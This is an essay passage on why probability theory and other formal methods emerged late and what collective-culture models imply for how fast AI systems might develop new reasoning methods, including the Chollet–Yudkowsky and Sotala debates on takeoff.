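The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the best-known explanation in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975). In its opening chapter, *An absent family of ideas*, he distinguishes two sides of probability: how strongly evidence supports a belief, and how often something like a die gives a particular result in the long run. He says that no sizeable group of thinkers had deliberately grasped either side before Pascal's time, and he finds none of the usual explanations for this satisfactory.

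Hacking's own explanation is that Europeans lacked the right idea of evidence. In the Middle Ages, an opinion was "probable" if respected authorities approved of it. Doctors and astrologers also relied on signs, such as a fever or a comet, which they read as a kind of testimony from nature. According to Shells and Pebbles' *On Hacking's Emergence of Probability* (2016), the key step in Hacking's account was when signs became evidence. Some signs proved right more often than others, and people began to treat how often a sign had been right as a reason to believe it.

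Hacking offers indirect support in a later chapter, *Evidence*. The problem of induction is the question of why the past should be any guide to the future. Philosophers now regard it as fundamental, and most other basic problems about knowledge go back to Plato or Aristotle. Yet apart from a few fragments, Hacking finds no trace of the problem of induction before the middle of the seventeenth century. He suggests that nobody could pose it without a concept of evidence.

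Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell disputed this history in *On the emergence of probability* (1979). Cicero had defined the probable as what usually happens, which is awkward for Hacking because it already connects belief with frequency. Franklin's *The Science of Conjecture* (2001) describes many other early examples. Medieval lawyers graded evidence and invented the "half-proof", and church lawyers who studied insurance and annuities understood well how to price a risk, though they seldom used exact numbers. Avicenna was answering sceptics about induction in the eleventh century.

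Franklin thinks people always had a rough working knowledge of probability but took a long time to make it explicit. He cites experiments in which six-month-old infants are surprised when a box of mostly pink balls yields a mostly yellow sample. Similarly, he says, everyone can see in perspective, but painters needed a very long time to work out the rules for drawing it.

Hacking replied to such critics that a few early ideas matter less than their widespread use, in politics and business as well as in books. That is reasonable, but it weakens his explanation. If people had the concept but rarely used it, the delay may have been due more to a lack of demand than to a gap in their thinking.

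Franklin's version is more useful to someone defending premise 3, because making a vague idea precise is hard intellectual work. A language model would have the modern concept of evidence, since it learns from millions of pages that use it. But it could still lack whatever concept comes next, and its developers would have no way of noticing.

### Numerals and algebra

Another explanation is that people lacked the mathematical tools. Europeans adopted Indian and Arabic numerals slowly from the thirteenth century onwards, and modern algebraic notation appeared only around 1600, shortly before Pascal and Fermat wrote their letters.

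But the first problems hardly needed either. Any Greek mathematician could have multiplied 6 by 6 by 6, and Pascal's division of the 64 pistoles uses little more than halving. The Greeks could also count combinations. Plutarch reports that the astronomer Hipparchus, in the second century BC, counted 103,049 compound statements that can be formed from ten simple ones. Nobody knew where this number came from until the 1990s, when mathematicians noticed that it is the number of ways to put brackets around a row of ten items. Counting these is much harder than counting the results of three dice.

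Missing mathematics explains the later steps better. De Moivre needed calculus to find his bell curve, Kolmogorov needed measure theory, and Boole needed a symbolic algebra to imitate before he could treat logic as algebra. An AI system starts with all of these. If the next important method depends on mathematics that doesn't exist yet, the system will have to develop that mathematics first, as people did.

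### Luck and lopsided dice

Many gamblers have thought of luck as a personal quality. As Utah State University's *Probability Origins* explains, if a lucky player throws more doubles than an unlucky one, there is no single probability of doubles to work out. Such beliefs can persist despite long experience of gambling. The ethnologist Stewart Culin reported in 1891 that Chinese gambling houses on the American east coast decorated their rooms in white, the colour of mourning, because the owners thought it would bring their customers bad luck.

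However, rejecting superstition was neither necessary nor sufficient for discovering probability. Cicero dismissed divination by lots as fraud and error in the first century BC, but he thought chance was unpredictable by definition. Cardano believed firmly in luck, yet he correctly tabulated the throws of two and three dice.

A lack of regular dice may also have slowed the development of probability. Understanding Uncertainty's *The development of probability* states that people could only think of results as equally likely once regular dice had replaced knucklebones. Jelmer Eerkens and Alex de Voogt measured 110 dice found in the Netherlands. Nearly 90 per cent of those from before AD 650 were visibly uneven, with one dimension more than 5 per cent longer than another, compared with less than 40 per cent of those from after 1450.

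The change is real, but it may have resulted from people's interest in equal chances rather than caused it. Ancient craftsmen could make a good cube when they wanted to. By the 1550s, English gamblers understood regular dice well enough to cheat with irregular ones. Norton (2023), in *Chance Combinatorics*, quotes an exposé that describes a die made slightly long in one direction, so that it seldom lands on 3 or 4. Cheats used a pair of these dice in a game that depended on totals of five and nine. You can't make either total without a 3 or a 4.

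None of this would hold up an AI system, which can simulate a perfect die as often as it likes.

### Running a game without knowing the chances

The philosopher of science John Norton has a simpler explanation, that ancient gamblers had no theory of probability because they didn't need one. *Lotteries, bookmaking and ancient randomizers* (Norton, 2022) separates two ways to analyse a game. A local analysis starts with the chance of each result and adds up those chances. A global analysis looks only at the game as a whole, which is often enough to learn everything you want to know.

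The French *Encyclopédie* gives the example of a lottery with ten tickets at 20 livres each and one prize of 150 livres. A player who does a local analysis finds that a ticket is worth 15 livres and costs 20. The operator collects 200 livres, pays out 150 and keeps 50, whoever wins. The operator would still keep 50 livres in a case Norton imagines, where someone picks the winners from a secret list designed to have no stable pattern, so that ordinary probabilities don't apply.

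A careful bookmaker tries to avoid judging the horses at all. Richard Proctor described how this works in a popular 1887 book that warned readers against gambling. In his example of a race with nine runners, customers have staked £300 on the favourite, at odds that return £1,100 if it wins, and £50 on the outsider, at longer odds that also return £1,100. The bookmaker has arranged the bets on the other seven horses to return the same amount. The stakes add up to £1,200, so he makes £100 whichever horse wins, and the customers take all the risk of being wrong about the horses. If too much money arrives for one horse, he shortens its odds or bets on it himself with another bookmaker.

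The same reasoning explains why the Greeks and Romans were content with knucklebones, although two of the sides come up far more often than the others. In a popular game, players took turns throwing four bones, and whoever made the winning throw, called a Venus, took the pot. Everyone threw the same bones under the same rules, so the game was fair even though some sides were more likely than others. Athenians filled most public offices by lot, and a citizen needed to know that everyone had the same chance, but not what that chance was. The Romans even made artificial knucklebones, which would be strange if they had wanted equally likely sides. The classicist Stephen Kidd had already argued in *Apeiron* (2020) that ancient gamblers played for a common stake and so had little reason to calculate.

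Norton accepts that some games are different. In a Genoese lottery, players choose numbers and the operator pays fixed prizes, so a badly chosen prize could ruin the operator. But even then, operators could probably manage without a theory. In a popular Chinese lottery of the nineteenth century, players picked one of about 36 figures and won 30 times their stake if it was drawn. If all the figures are equally likely, the house keeps about a sixth of the money staked in the long run. There is little sign that the owners ever calculated this, and they could have copied the prizes of houses that stayed in business.

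People can work hard to improve the methods they know about without feeling any need for one that nobody has thought of. The Romans had no idea that they were missing anything, and AI developers could be equally unaware, even though, unlike a Roman gambler, they spend enormous sums to make their systems reason better.

### Why probability was not bound to appear

Norton thinks historians should ask "why did probability theory ever emerge at all?" They usually ask why it took so long, which Norton thinks wrongly assumes that people were certain to find it eventually.

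He points out that the theory is odd because people use the word "chance" for events that follow no rule, so a set of rules for chance sounds like a contradiction. A tumbling bone and a jar of shuffled lots are also physically different. Someone might have hoped to find a theory of one or the other, but had no reason to expect a single theory to cover both and every other random device.

Even the counting is less obvious than it looks, because it depends on how dice behave. Schoolchildren learn, as if it were arithmetic, that a six and a five count as two cases and a double six as one, but physicists have to count photons differently. If dice behaved like photons, the 21 combinations of two dice would all be equally likely, and a double six would come up once in 21 throws instead of once in 36.

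The connection between chances and results is also hard to state. A die has six equally likely faces, but six throws will show each face exactly once only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Bernoulli's law of large numbers shows only that roughly equal proportions are very probable over many throws, so it uses probability to explain probability. Philosophers still disagree about what "probability" means.

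Norton's later paper makes it hard to say when the delay ended. He argues that gamblers and mathematicians had a small but complete theory, which he calls chance combinatorics, well before Pascal and Fermat, and that the two men's letters added nothing fundamental to it. Its users counted equally likely cases and turned the counts into fair bets. If one result has seven chances and another has five, the player who backs the first should stake seven coins against five. But the theory had no exact link to long-run frequencies and no direct way to compare chances in different games. Norton thinks this is why Isaac Newton gave a strangely roundabout answer when the diarist Samuel Pepys asked him for such a comparison in 1693.

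Norton's two arguments have opposite effects on premise 3. If gamblers had no use for a theory, its absence is no evidence that it was hard to find. But if the theory depends on several strange ideas that seem obvious only afterwards, it was hard to find, and people might easily have taken longer. His view also makes the history less useful for forecasting, because the time taken by something that happened once, and did not have to happen at all, is weak evidence of how long it would usually take.

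### What the Greeks had, and what survives

Vădan (2022) argues in *Foreseeing the Past* that the Greeks dealt with uncertainty quite well, though not in mathematics books. This answers the economist Peter Bernstein, who called it "astonishing" that they had no theory of probability, and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that Greek ingenuity had reached its limits.

In about 211 BC the city of Miletus raised money by offering 30 drachmas a month for life to anyone who paid 3,600, and citizens bought 39 of these annuities. If the city could invest the money at 12 per cent, it would earn 16,848 drachmas a year and pay out 14,040, and the difference would grow as people died. But buyers could name someone else to receive the payments, and about two-thirds of the annuities went to young people. The buyers evidently knew that the young live longer. The city charged the same price for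 every age, as the English government was still doing when Halley complained about it 1,900 years later.

Greek merchants also borrowed money for voyages and repaid it only if the ship came back. One contract set interest at about 22 per cent in the best sailing season and 30 per cent later in the year. Vădan treats this as a careful estimate of risk, and cites the historian Alain Bresson's figures that one ship in five sank early in the season and one in three at the end. The two sets of figures can't both be right. A lender who charges 22 per cent and loses one loan in five gets back less than 98 drachmas for every 100 lent, and does even worse on the later loans. Lenders clearly charged more when the danger was greater, but that is weaker evidence that they calculated the risk.

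Vădan shows that the Greeks could compare risks, put a price on them and speak of one chance in a hundred, so they were not too superstitious or too passive to think about risk. But none of his examples shows anyone combining two chances by a rule. De Méré failed at this step, and it is what makes probability a formal reasoning method. Vădan therefore goes too far when he concludes that ancient and modern probability differ more in form than in substance.

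The ancients may also have done more than we know. Vădan cites Reviel Netz's estimate that only 3 to 5 per cent of ancient mathematical texts survive. A lost book on numbers by the philosopher Xenocrates may have dealt with combinations. Still, a speaker in Cicero's book on divination gives a hundred Venus throws in a row as an example of something too unlikely to be luck. He doesn't try to say how unlikely that is, which suggests that no calculation was widely known.

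The number of mathematicians shrank under the Roman Empire and was negligible by the fifth century. Stoic logic disappeared for over a thousand years. In probability, Cardano's book was not printed for about a century, and no one is known to have used the fifteenth-century solution to the problem of points.

A shortage of scholars cannot fully explain the delay, because medieval universities had plenty of them. Over several centuries, some wrote at length about doubtful evidence without developing a way to calculate probabilities, though few were mathematicians. AI systems should be held back much less by a shortage of researchers or by lost work, because developers can run many copies of a model and keep everything it writes. But thousands of copies can still all neglect the same question.

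### Weak rewards for theory

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, made the more general claim that "theoretical discovery is fairly inefficient", meaning that people often leave important ideas undiscovered long after they have everything they need to find them. He was drawing an analogy with financial markets, which economists call efficient when no easy profits remain.

Muehlhauser's examples come mostly from philosophy. Until 1989, philosophers did not seriously discuss how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right, although he thinks all the necessary ideas were available to Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832. I. J. Good suggested an intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before his famous paper on it, but no professional philosopher analysed the argument until 2010. Philosophers did not bring new tools for reasoning about causes into their theories of rational choice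 until 2003. His explanation is that theorists often gain little personally from such work. He took this as good news, because someone who cares about a neglected question may find easy discoveries.

He also gave an example that doesn't fit. Many capable people work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, and progress there can establish a philosopher's reputation. Yet a workshop at MIRI had just produced many easy results, and he couldn't explain why no one had found them earlier. MIRI had also offered a philosopher $20,000 to write up its results for academic journals, but she gave up because it was too much work. One reader suggested that this kind of difficulty might be partly why theory moves slowly.

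Other readers thought the discoveries had never been easy. One argued that philosophers search an enormous space of possible ideas with almost no systematic methods, and that a solved problem looks obvious within a generation or two. This reader challenged Muehlhauser to name an easy discovery that nobody had made yet. Another said the path from one idea to the next looks direct only in hindsight. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, said that when he had a promising idea, someone else had nearly always explored it already. He said he made progress mainly when a problem needed several tools and few people knew all of them.

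Psychologists have good evidence for the bias these readers had in mind. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told the result rated it considerably more likely than people who had not. It is easy to make the same mistake about early probability. The disease problem takes two lines of arithmetic once you have seen the answer, but more than 200 years after Bayes, most of the Harvard students and doctors got it wrong.

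Appealing to hindsight bias can mislead in the other direction. If a defender of premise 3 answers every example of an easy idea by saying that it only looks easy now, no evidence could show that people had missed something simple.

### Bell's theorem

One of Muehlhauser's readers suggested Bell's theorem, from physics, as a test case. The theorem needs only first-year university mathematics, but it appeared about 30 years after the paper that raised the question. Einstein, who helped write that paper, never found the theorem.

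In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues considered pairs of particles that give perfectly matching results even when they are far apart. In 1964 the Irish physicist John Bell proved that if quantum mechanics is correct and a test on one particle does not affect the other, the results cannot have been fixed when the particles left their common source, which is the natural explanation for the match.

A later, simpler version of the proof takes a few lines. Suppose each particle can face one of three tests, A, B or C, and always answers yes or no. When both particles face the same test, they always agree, so they must be carrying the same list of three answers. There are only two possible answers, so at least two of the three must be the same. Write P(A = B) for the chance that test A on one particle gives the same answer as test B on the other. Then

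P(A = B) + P(B = C) + P(A = C) ≥ 1.

For suitable tests on particles of light, quantum mechanics predicts a chance of 1/4 for each of the three pairs, which adds up to only 3/4. Experiments agree with quantum mechanics.

Neglect explains much of the 30-year delay. Most physicists thought the question was philosophy and that the mathematician John von Neumann had settled it in 1932. Grete Hermann found the flaw in his argument by 1935, and hardly anyone noticed. Bell worked on particle physics and accelerators for a living and wrote his paper while on leave.

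But Einstein cared about the question until he died in 1955, and so did some of the best physicists of his time. They treated it as a disagreement about how to interpret the theory. Bell's achievement was to see that the two sides predicted different numbers, which hadn't occurred to them. The short proof above also makes his work look easier than it was, because people found that proof only after he had shown them what to prove.

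### Hard ideas and neglected ones

An idea can take a long time to develop because it is hard or because almost nobody is working on it. Dates alone don't distinguish the two cases, so you also need to know who tried and whether they succeeded. A record of able people failing is much better evidence of difficulty than a long period with no recorded attempts.

No one is known to have tried to calculate the chances of dice in the 11,000 years or so before *De Vetula*, so we can learn almost nothing from those years about how hard the calculation was. We can learn more from the 160 years between Pacioli's printed version of the problem of points and Pascal's solution. Cardano and Tartaglia both failed to solve it, but Pascal and Fermat needed only a few months, and Huygens also succeeded. The problem was hard enough that good mathematicians could give it some of their time and fail, but it did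 not need 160 years of work.

In logic, Leibniz and De Morgan both tried to find rules for relations and got them wrong, so the problem was hard. But few people worked on it in the years between the two, and much of the best earlier work was unavailable to them.

Premise 3 is therefore true of some steps, but it doesn't explain most of the calendar time. Difficulty caused some delays of years or decades, and perhaps a few longer ones. Much of the remaining delay came from lack of interest, lost books and the small number of people working on these questions.

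| Proposed cause | Evidence | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| No concept of evidence | Philosophers rarely discussed induction before the seventeenth century | Not for concepts people already have, but possibly for new ones |
| Missing mathematics | De Moivre needed calculus and Boole needed symbolic algebra | Only if the next method needs mathematics that doesn't exist yet |
| Belief in luck or fate | Gamblers treated luck as a personal quality | No |
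| Irregular dice | Most early dice from the Netherlands were visibly uneven | No |
| No practical need | Lotteries and bookmakers can profit without knowing any chances | Unlikely, as developers pay heavily for better reasoning |
| Few workers and lost work | Perhaps 3 to 5 per cent of ancient mathematical texts survive | Much less, if developers assign enough copies to the problem |
| Weak rewards for theory | Philosophers ignored Good's argument for about 50 years | Depends on what developers train and pay their systems to do |
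| Hard ideas | Tartaglia, Leibniz and d'Alembert all tried and failed | Yes, though a faster or abler thinker might need less time |

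## Discovery by accumulated culture

A shortage of workers and the loss of their books slowed the invention of formal methods. Some anthropologists think the same problems have limited invention throughout human history. In their view, hard inventions come from large groups who copy and improve on one another's work, and even very clever individuals add little on their own. If so, the speed of discovery depends largely on how many minds share what they know and how accurately they pass it on. AI systems differ greatly from people in both respects.

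### What clever people fail to work out

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to find a route through the Arctic, with two ships, a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in northern Canada, and every man on the expedition died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on that island for nearly a thousand years, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that the sailors were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had two years to think, but never learned the skills they needed to live there. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and he and his crew survived.

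Local people can lose such knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but did not know how to make them. They went without these tools for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced them.

Boyd and colleagues think that people can build up this kind of knowledge without understanding it. An archer who copies every feature of the best bow in the village will copy the one that matters, even if he doesn't know which it is. Accidents also help. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak for shooting by fixing a wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a ship's rudder. It worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, but were so embarrassed by their crude rudders that they hid them under the waterline. They soon found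 that a rudder placed there kept the kayak straight enough to aim a gun. Hunters spent the next 50 years improving the design.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, call a population that shares ideas in this way a collective brain. They expect it to invent faster if it is larger and its members think in more varied ways. As evidence, they cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, in which people with the same surname produced more patents if they lived in more diverse counties. They also treat multiple discovery as a sign that the ideas circulating in a community matter more than any one genius.

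Better connections usually help too, but only up to a point. If everyone can see what everyone else is doing, they may all settle on the same early success. In 1900, for example, more than a third of the cars made in the United States were electric. After Ford's Model T appeared in 1908, with a lower price and a longer range, electric cars largely vanished from American roads for a century.

### How many people it takes to keep a skill

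Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Europeans who arrived in the eighteenth century recorded a Tasmanian toolkit of about 24 items, while people 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools. One site had one bone tool for every 3 stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago, and none soon after that.

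Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, suggests that isolation left the Tasmanians with too few people to learn from. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by

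Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N).

- z̄ is the average skill, and Δz̄ is its change from one generation to the next.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- α is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the original.
- β is how much learners' results vary.
- ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

The formula follows from Henrich's model of copying errors, which assumes that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. If the best person has skill *h*, the most common result is *h* − α, and the long tail pulls the average up to *h* − α + βε. Among N learners, the best is typically β ln N above the average. So a generation gains β ln N by copying the best person instead of an average one, and loses α − βε through imperfect copying.

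Skill grows only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that N must exceed a critical population

N* = e^(α/β − ε).

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. If it is 7, N* is e^6.423, or about 616 people. The table shows, in multiples of β, how skills of different difficulty change if the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

| α/β | Critical population N* | Change per generation, N = 4,000 | Change per generation, N = 1,000 |
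|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | About 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

A skill with a ratio of 8 improves in the larger population and decays in the smaller one, while easier skills improve in both. This would explain how the Tasmanians could lose some tools while making better stone ones. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians could learn a given skill from one another. But he had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, so the model shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

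### Islands, fishing nets and knots

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same pattern elsewhere in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010). They compared the fishing tools that ten Pacific island groups used at about the time of European contact. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71. Kline and Boyd also counted the parts of each tool. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a crab trap with a baited lever as 16. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones, but there were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people and only 19 kinds. Ten island groups are also a very small sample, especially when one of them, Hawaii, had more than 15 times as many people as any other.

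Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea more directly in an experiment for *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013). They had 366 people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. They then had 15 attempts to make one or the other, and could learn from their group as they went. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep making both objects.

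Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers instead, in *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (2014). They asked people to recreate a complicated picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and then write instructions for the next generation. Each version of the experiment had ten generations of five people. Some people got instructions from one member of the previous generation and others from all five. By the tenth generation, the least skilled person with five teachers did better than the most skilled person with one. The researchers also taught a first generation to tie rock-climbing knots, and later generations forgot them more slowly if each person had five teachers.

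Other experiments gave conflicting results. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had successive generations of people make paper planes, and the smallest populations improved the most. Fay and colleagues conclude that a larger population may help only under specific conditions.

The strongest criticism came from archaeologists and philosophers. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that Henrich's result depends on everyone copying the best person. If people copy only their parents, or the most common practice, a larger population has no advantage. The result also depends on defining a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found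 that population size matters much less if complexity means how much a thing's parts depend on one another.

They also dispute the facts about Tasmania. Bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After they stopped making them, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and learned a large body of songs and stories, all of which are harder. Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complexity, and only two supported a population effect. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found richer toolkits in larger populations in a sample of 40 farming and herding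 groups. Its lead author, Mark Collard, is also one of the critics.

*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, points out that the 2004 paper had already considered learning from parents. If people copy their parents some of the time and the best person the rest of the time, skills change more slowly but the critical population stays the same. The reply also says that many of the negative studies wrongly used a census of one group instead of the number of people who share information, since hunter-gatherers often learn from neighbouring groups. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can count the people who shared ideas in a society that left no records. The reply leaves the objections about Tasmania to a separate paper.

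The experiments show that having more people to learn from can help, at least with some tasks. How much population size explains about real societies is still unclear, and Henrich's formula is too uncertain for calculating how long any real invention should have taken.

### From crafts to proofs

Formal methods seem to break Henrich's rule. Netz estimates that there were about 1,000 Greek mathematicians in 1,000 years. If each worked for 30 years, only about 30 were active at once, and by Henrich's formula 30 people can't sustain any skill with a ratio above 4. Probability theory began with even fewer people, since Pascal and Fermat made most of their progress in letters to each other.

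The likely explanation is that a proof is much easier to pass on than the skill of building a canoe. An apprentice has to guess which of his teacher's movements matter, but a reader can see and check every step of a proof. Even a copyist who doesn't understand the proof can reproduce it well enough for a later mathematician to use. In Henrich's terms, writing and proof make α very small. If α/β is 1, the critical population is about 1.5, so two people who can reliably write to each other are enough.

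Many results in logic and probability were lost, but not through the gradual decline over generations that Henrich describes. Stoic logic was lost because people stopped copying the books. The fifteenth-century manuscript with the right answer to the problem of points survived intact, but hardly anyone read it. The collective-brain account explains these cases better than the formula does because it also covers how well people are connected. Pascal's solution had more influence than the earlier one partly because he lived in a city where a visitor like Huygens could hear about the problem.

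A bigger difference is that formal methods depend on understanding. Hunters could improve a kayak without knowing why it worked, because they could see whether it went straight. Gamblers couldn't test Cardano's rule for dividing the stakes or de Méré's second bet this way, because the errors were too small to notice in play. Copying the most successful gambler would mostly have meant copying the luckiest, so trial and error, even over many generations, is a very poor way to find the probability calculus.

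Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, adapted Henrich's model to cover science and mathematics. His main change was to make copying losses grow with the amount there is to learn. Average skill then stops rising when it reaches

(β/α) × (ε + ln N).

With his example values, 100 people would reach a level of 1.3 and 10,000 people only 2.4. In a more detailed simulation, he gave each person a fixed amount of effort to spend in a lifetime, first on learning what was already known and then on adding to it. Eventually learning took all of that effort, and progress stopped. Beyond 100 or 1,000 people, depending on whom they copied, extra people made no difference.

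Mathematics has some of these symptoms. British students learn it roughly in the order in which people discovered it, and Mesoudi found that even master's students learned nothing discovered after about 1900. The peak age at which scientists and inventors make major advances also rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000, because their training took longer.

Some inventions make learning or discovery easier. When Mesoudi added these to the simulation, progress was slow for a long time, then became very fast and finally levelled off. Logic has a similar history, with 2,000 slow years followed by 89 fast ones, and Boole's algebra and Peano's notation did make later work easier. But many other models produce a curve of that shape, so the similarity is only weak evidence that easier learning caused logic to speed up.

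### Chollet and Yudkowsky on civilisation

Chollet applied the collective view to AI in a 2017 essay, which Yudkowsky quotes at length in his reply on MIRI's website. He argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would have had a language of a few thousand words, no writing and little to think about. People with exceptionally high IQs today don't gain exceptional power or solve most of the world's great problems. Chollet expects that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no single AI will then be able to build a better one, just as no single person can. An AI with a better brain would still depend on the rest of the system, where other bottlenecks would slow it down.

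Yudkowsky's main objection is that the same argument would imply that humans could not do much more than chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee also depends on its environment and its companions. He thinks that comparing people with one another is misleading, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein did not have a brain 100 times the normal size, so his career is weak evidence of what such a brain could do.

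Yudkowsky also argues that people pool their intelligence badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game over the internet against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in a forum and had four strong young players to advise them. Yudkowsky concludes that one mind can beat a thousand others if it is slightly better than each of them, because speech connects brains so slowly.

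That game shows how badly a crowd can combine its efforts over a few months. It is poor evidence against cumulative culture, because Kasparov had spent his life studying openings and endgames that other players had worked out over several centuries. A fair test would match the crowd against someone with Kasparov's talent who had never seen a chess book.

AlphaGo Zero came closer to such a test. In October 2017, a few weeks before Chollet's essay, DeepMind announced that the program had learned Go from nothing but the rules. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a more general system couldn't similarly overtake human knowledge of how to reason. He said that human civilisation also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

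The program showed that a machine can replace a tradition with a huge number of its own attempts, at least where it can score each attempt automatically. The achievement looked less complete in 2023, when Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman program that had also learned by playing itself. He used a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. Playing only against itself had left KataGo with a weakness that an outsider could exploit. Henrich and Muthukrishna would expect much the same of a population without enough variety.

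The two men also disagree about how fast civilisation has improved itself so far. Chollet considers the pace roughly linear, and argues that physics, for example, advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent science and blames bureaucracy for it, but says that a graph of world output refutes it as a general rule. Output and scientific insight are different things, so each man could be right about the one he chose.

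Henrich's model cannot settle this because it leaves out the feedback loop they are arguing about. In the model, better skills don't make anyone a better learner or increase the population. If the population N stays the same, skill rises linearly, by the same amount in every generation. An AI that improved its successors' ability to learn would change α and β, which the model holds fixed.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

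The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a case similar to Chollet's in his book *Reflections on Intelligence*. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, considers it the most persuasive version he has seen. Vinding says that thirty humans without any inherited knowledge would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees do. People have a modest ability to add to a shared store of knowledge, and this ability becomes powerful when millions of them use it. Much of that knowledge, such as how to turn the right handles on an oil rig, is tacit, meaning that people can use it but have never put it into words. He argues that an AI would have to learn all this by slow trial and error, so it would do better to trade with people than to replace them.

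Sotala gives two replies. The first is that tacit knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which machines were already learning to do well when he wrote in 2017. The second is that businesses have a reason to install sensors and reorganise their work so that AI systems can get the information they need. He thought that by the time AI reached human level, much less of this knowledge might exist only in people's heads.

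In his other reply, he accepts that groups matter more than individuals and asks what happens if the group is made up of machines. He takes this idea from J. Storrs Hall, who thought that each AI would at first gain more from trading with the rest of the economy than from improving itself alone. But an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would rather hire another AI for an hour's work than wait six weeks for a human to do it. The machines would increasingly deal only with one another. Hall imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to 5 billion in ten years, doubling about every seven months. So even if Vinding is right that no single mind can do much alone, takeoff could still be fast.

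One of Sotala's readers replied that machines would still have to wait for factories and deliveries, which might stretch takeoff over decades. Work on logic or probability would not have to wait for them. Tacit knowledge is also a weaker obstacle in these fields, because the purpose of a formal method is to make the rules explicit. Researchers do have some tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which problems are worth attempting, and it is less clear how much of this an AI can learn from published work.

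### What machines inherit and what they can share

Another of Sotala's readers, the AI safety researcher Vadim Kosoy, pointed out that an advanced AI will start with everything humanity has already learned. This is almost literally true of formal reasoning methods, because a language model learns probability, logic and statistics from textbooks during months of training, whereas people took 2,300 years, from Aristotle to Turing, to develop them. The model also avoids the limit in Mesoudi's simulation, at least in its original form. People spend a growing part of their lives learning what is already known and then die, but every copy of a trained network starts with what the network has learned. The learning still has to be done, but once for each model instead of once for each researcher.

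Inherited culture can't supply methods that nobody has invented, however, and it may already include the easy ones. Henrich says that within a few generations, people will have made most of the improvements to a craft that ordinary experience suggests, leaving only those that are "nonintuitive and difficult-to-figure-out". If the same is true of reasoning, the next method could take more work to find than probability did. The history offers some reason to doubt this, since easy steps sometimes went untaken for centuries because nobody was looking for them, and more may remain in subjects that few people have studied.

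AI systems can also share what they learn far more fully than people can, an advantage the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has stressed since 2023. A person can only describe or demonstrate what they have learned, and the listener has to rebuild it in a different brain. Copies of a neural network have identical connections, so a change that works in one works in all of them. Developers already use this in training, where thousands of copies each process different text. The training program averages the changes calculated from each copy's text and applies the result to every copy. Once a model is in use, its connections usually stay fixed, so anything one copy works out reaches the others only through written notes or later training, which is closer to how people share knowledge.

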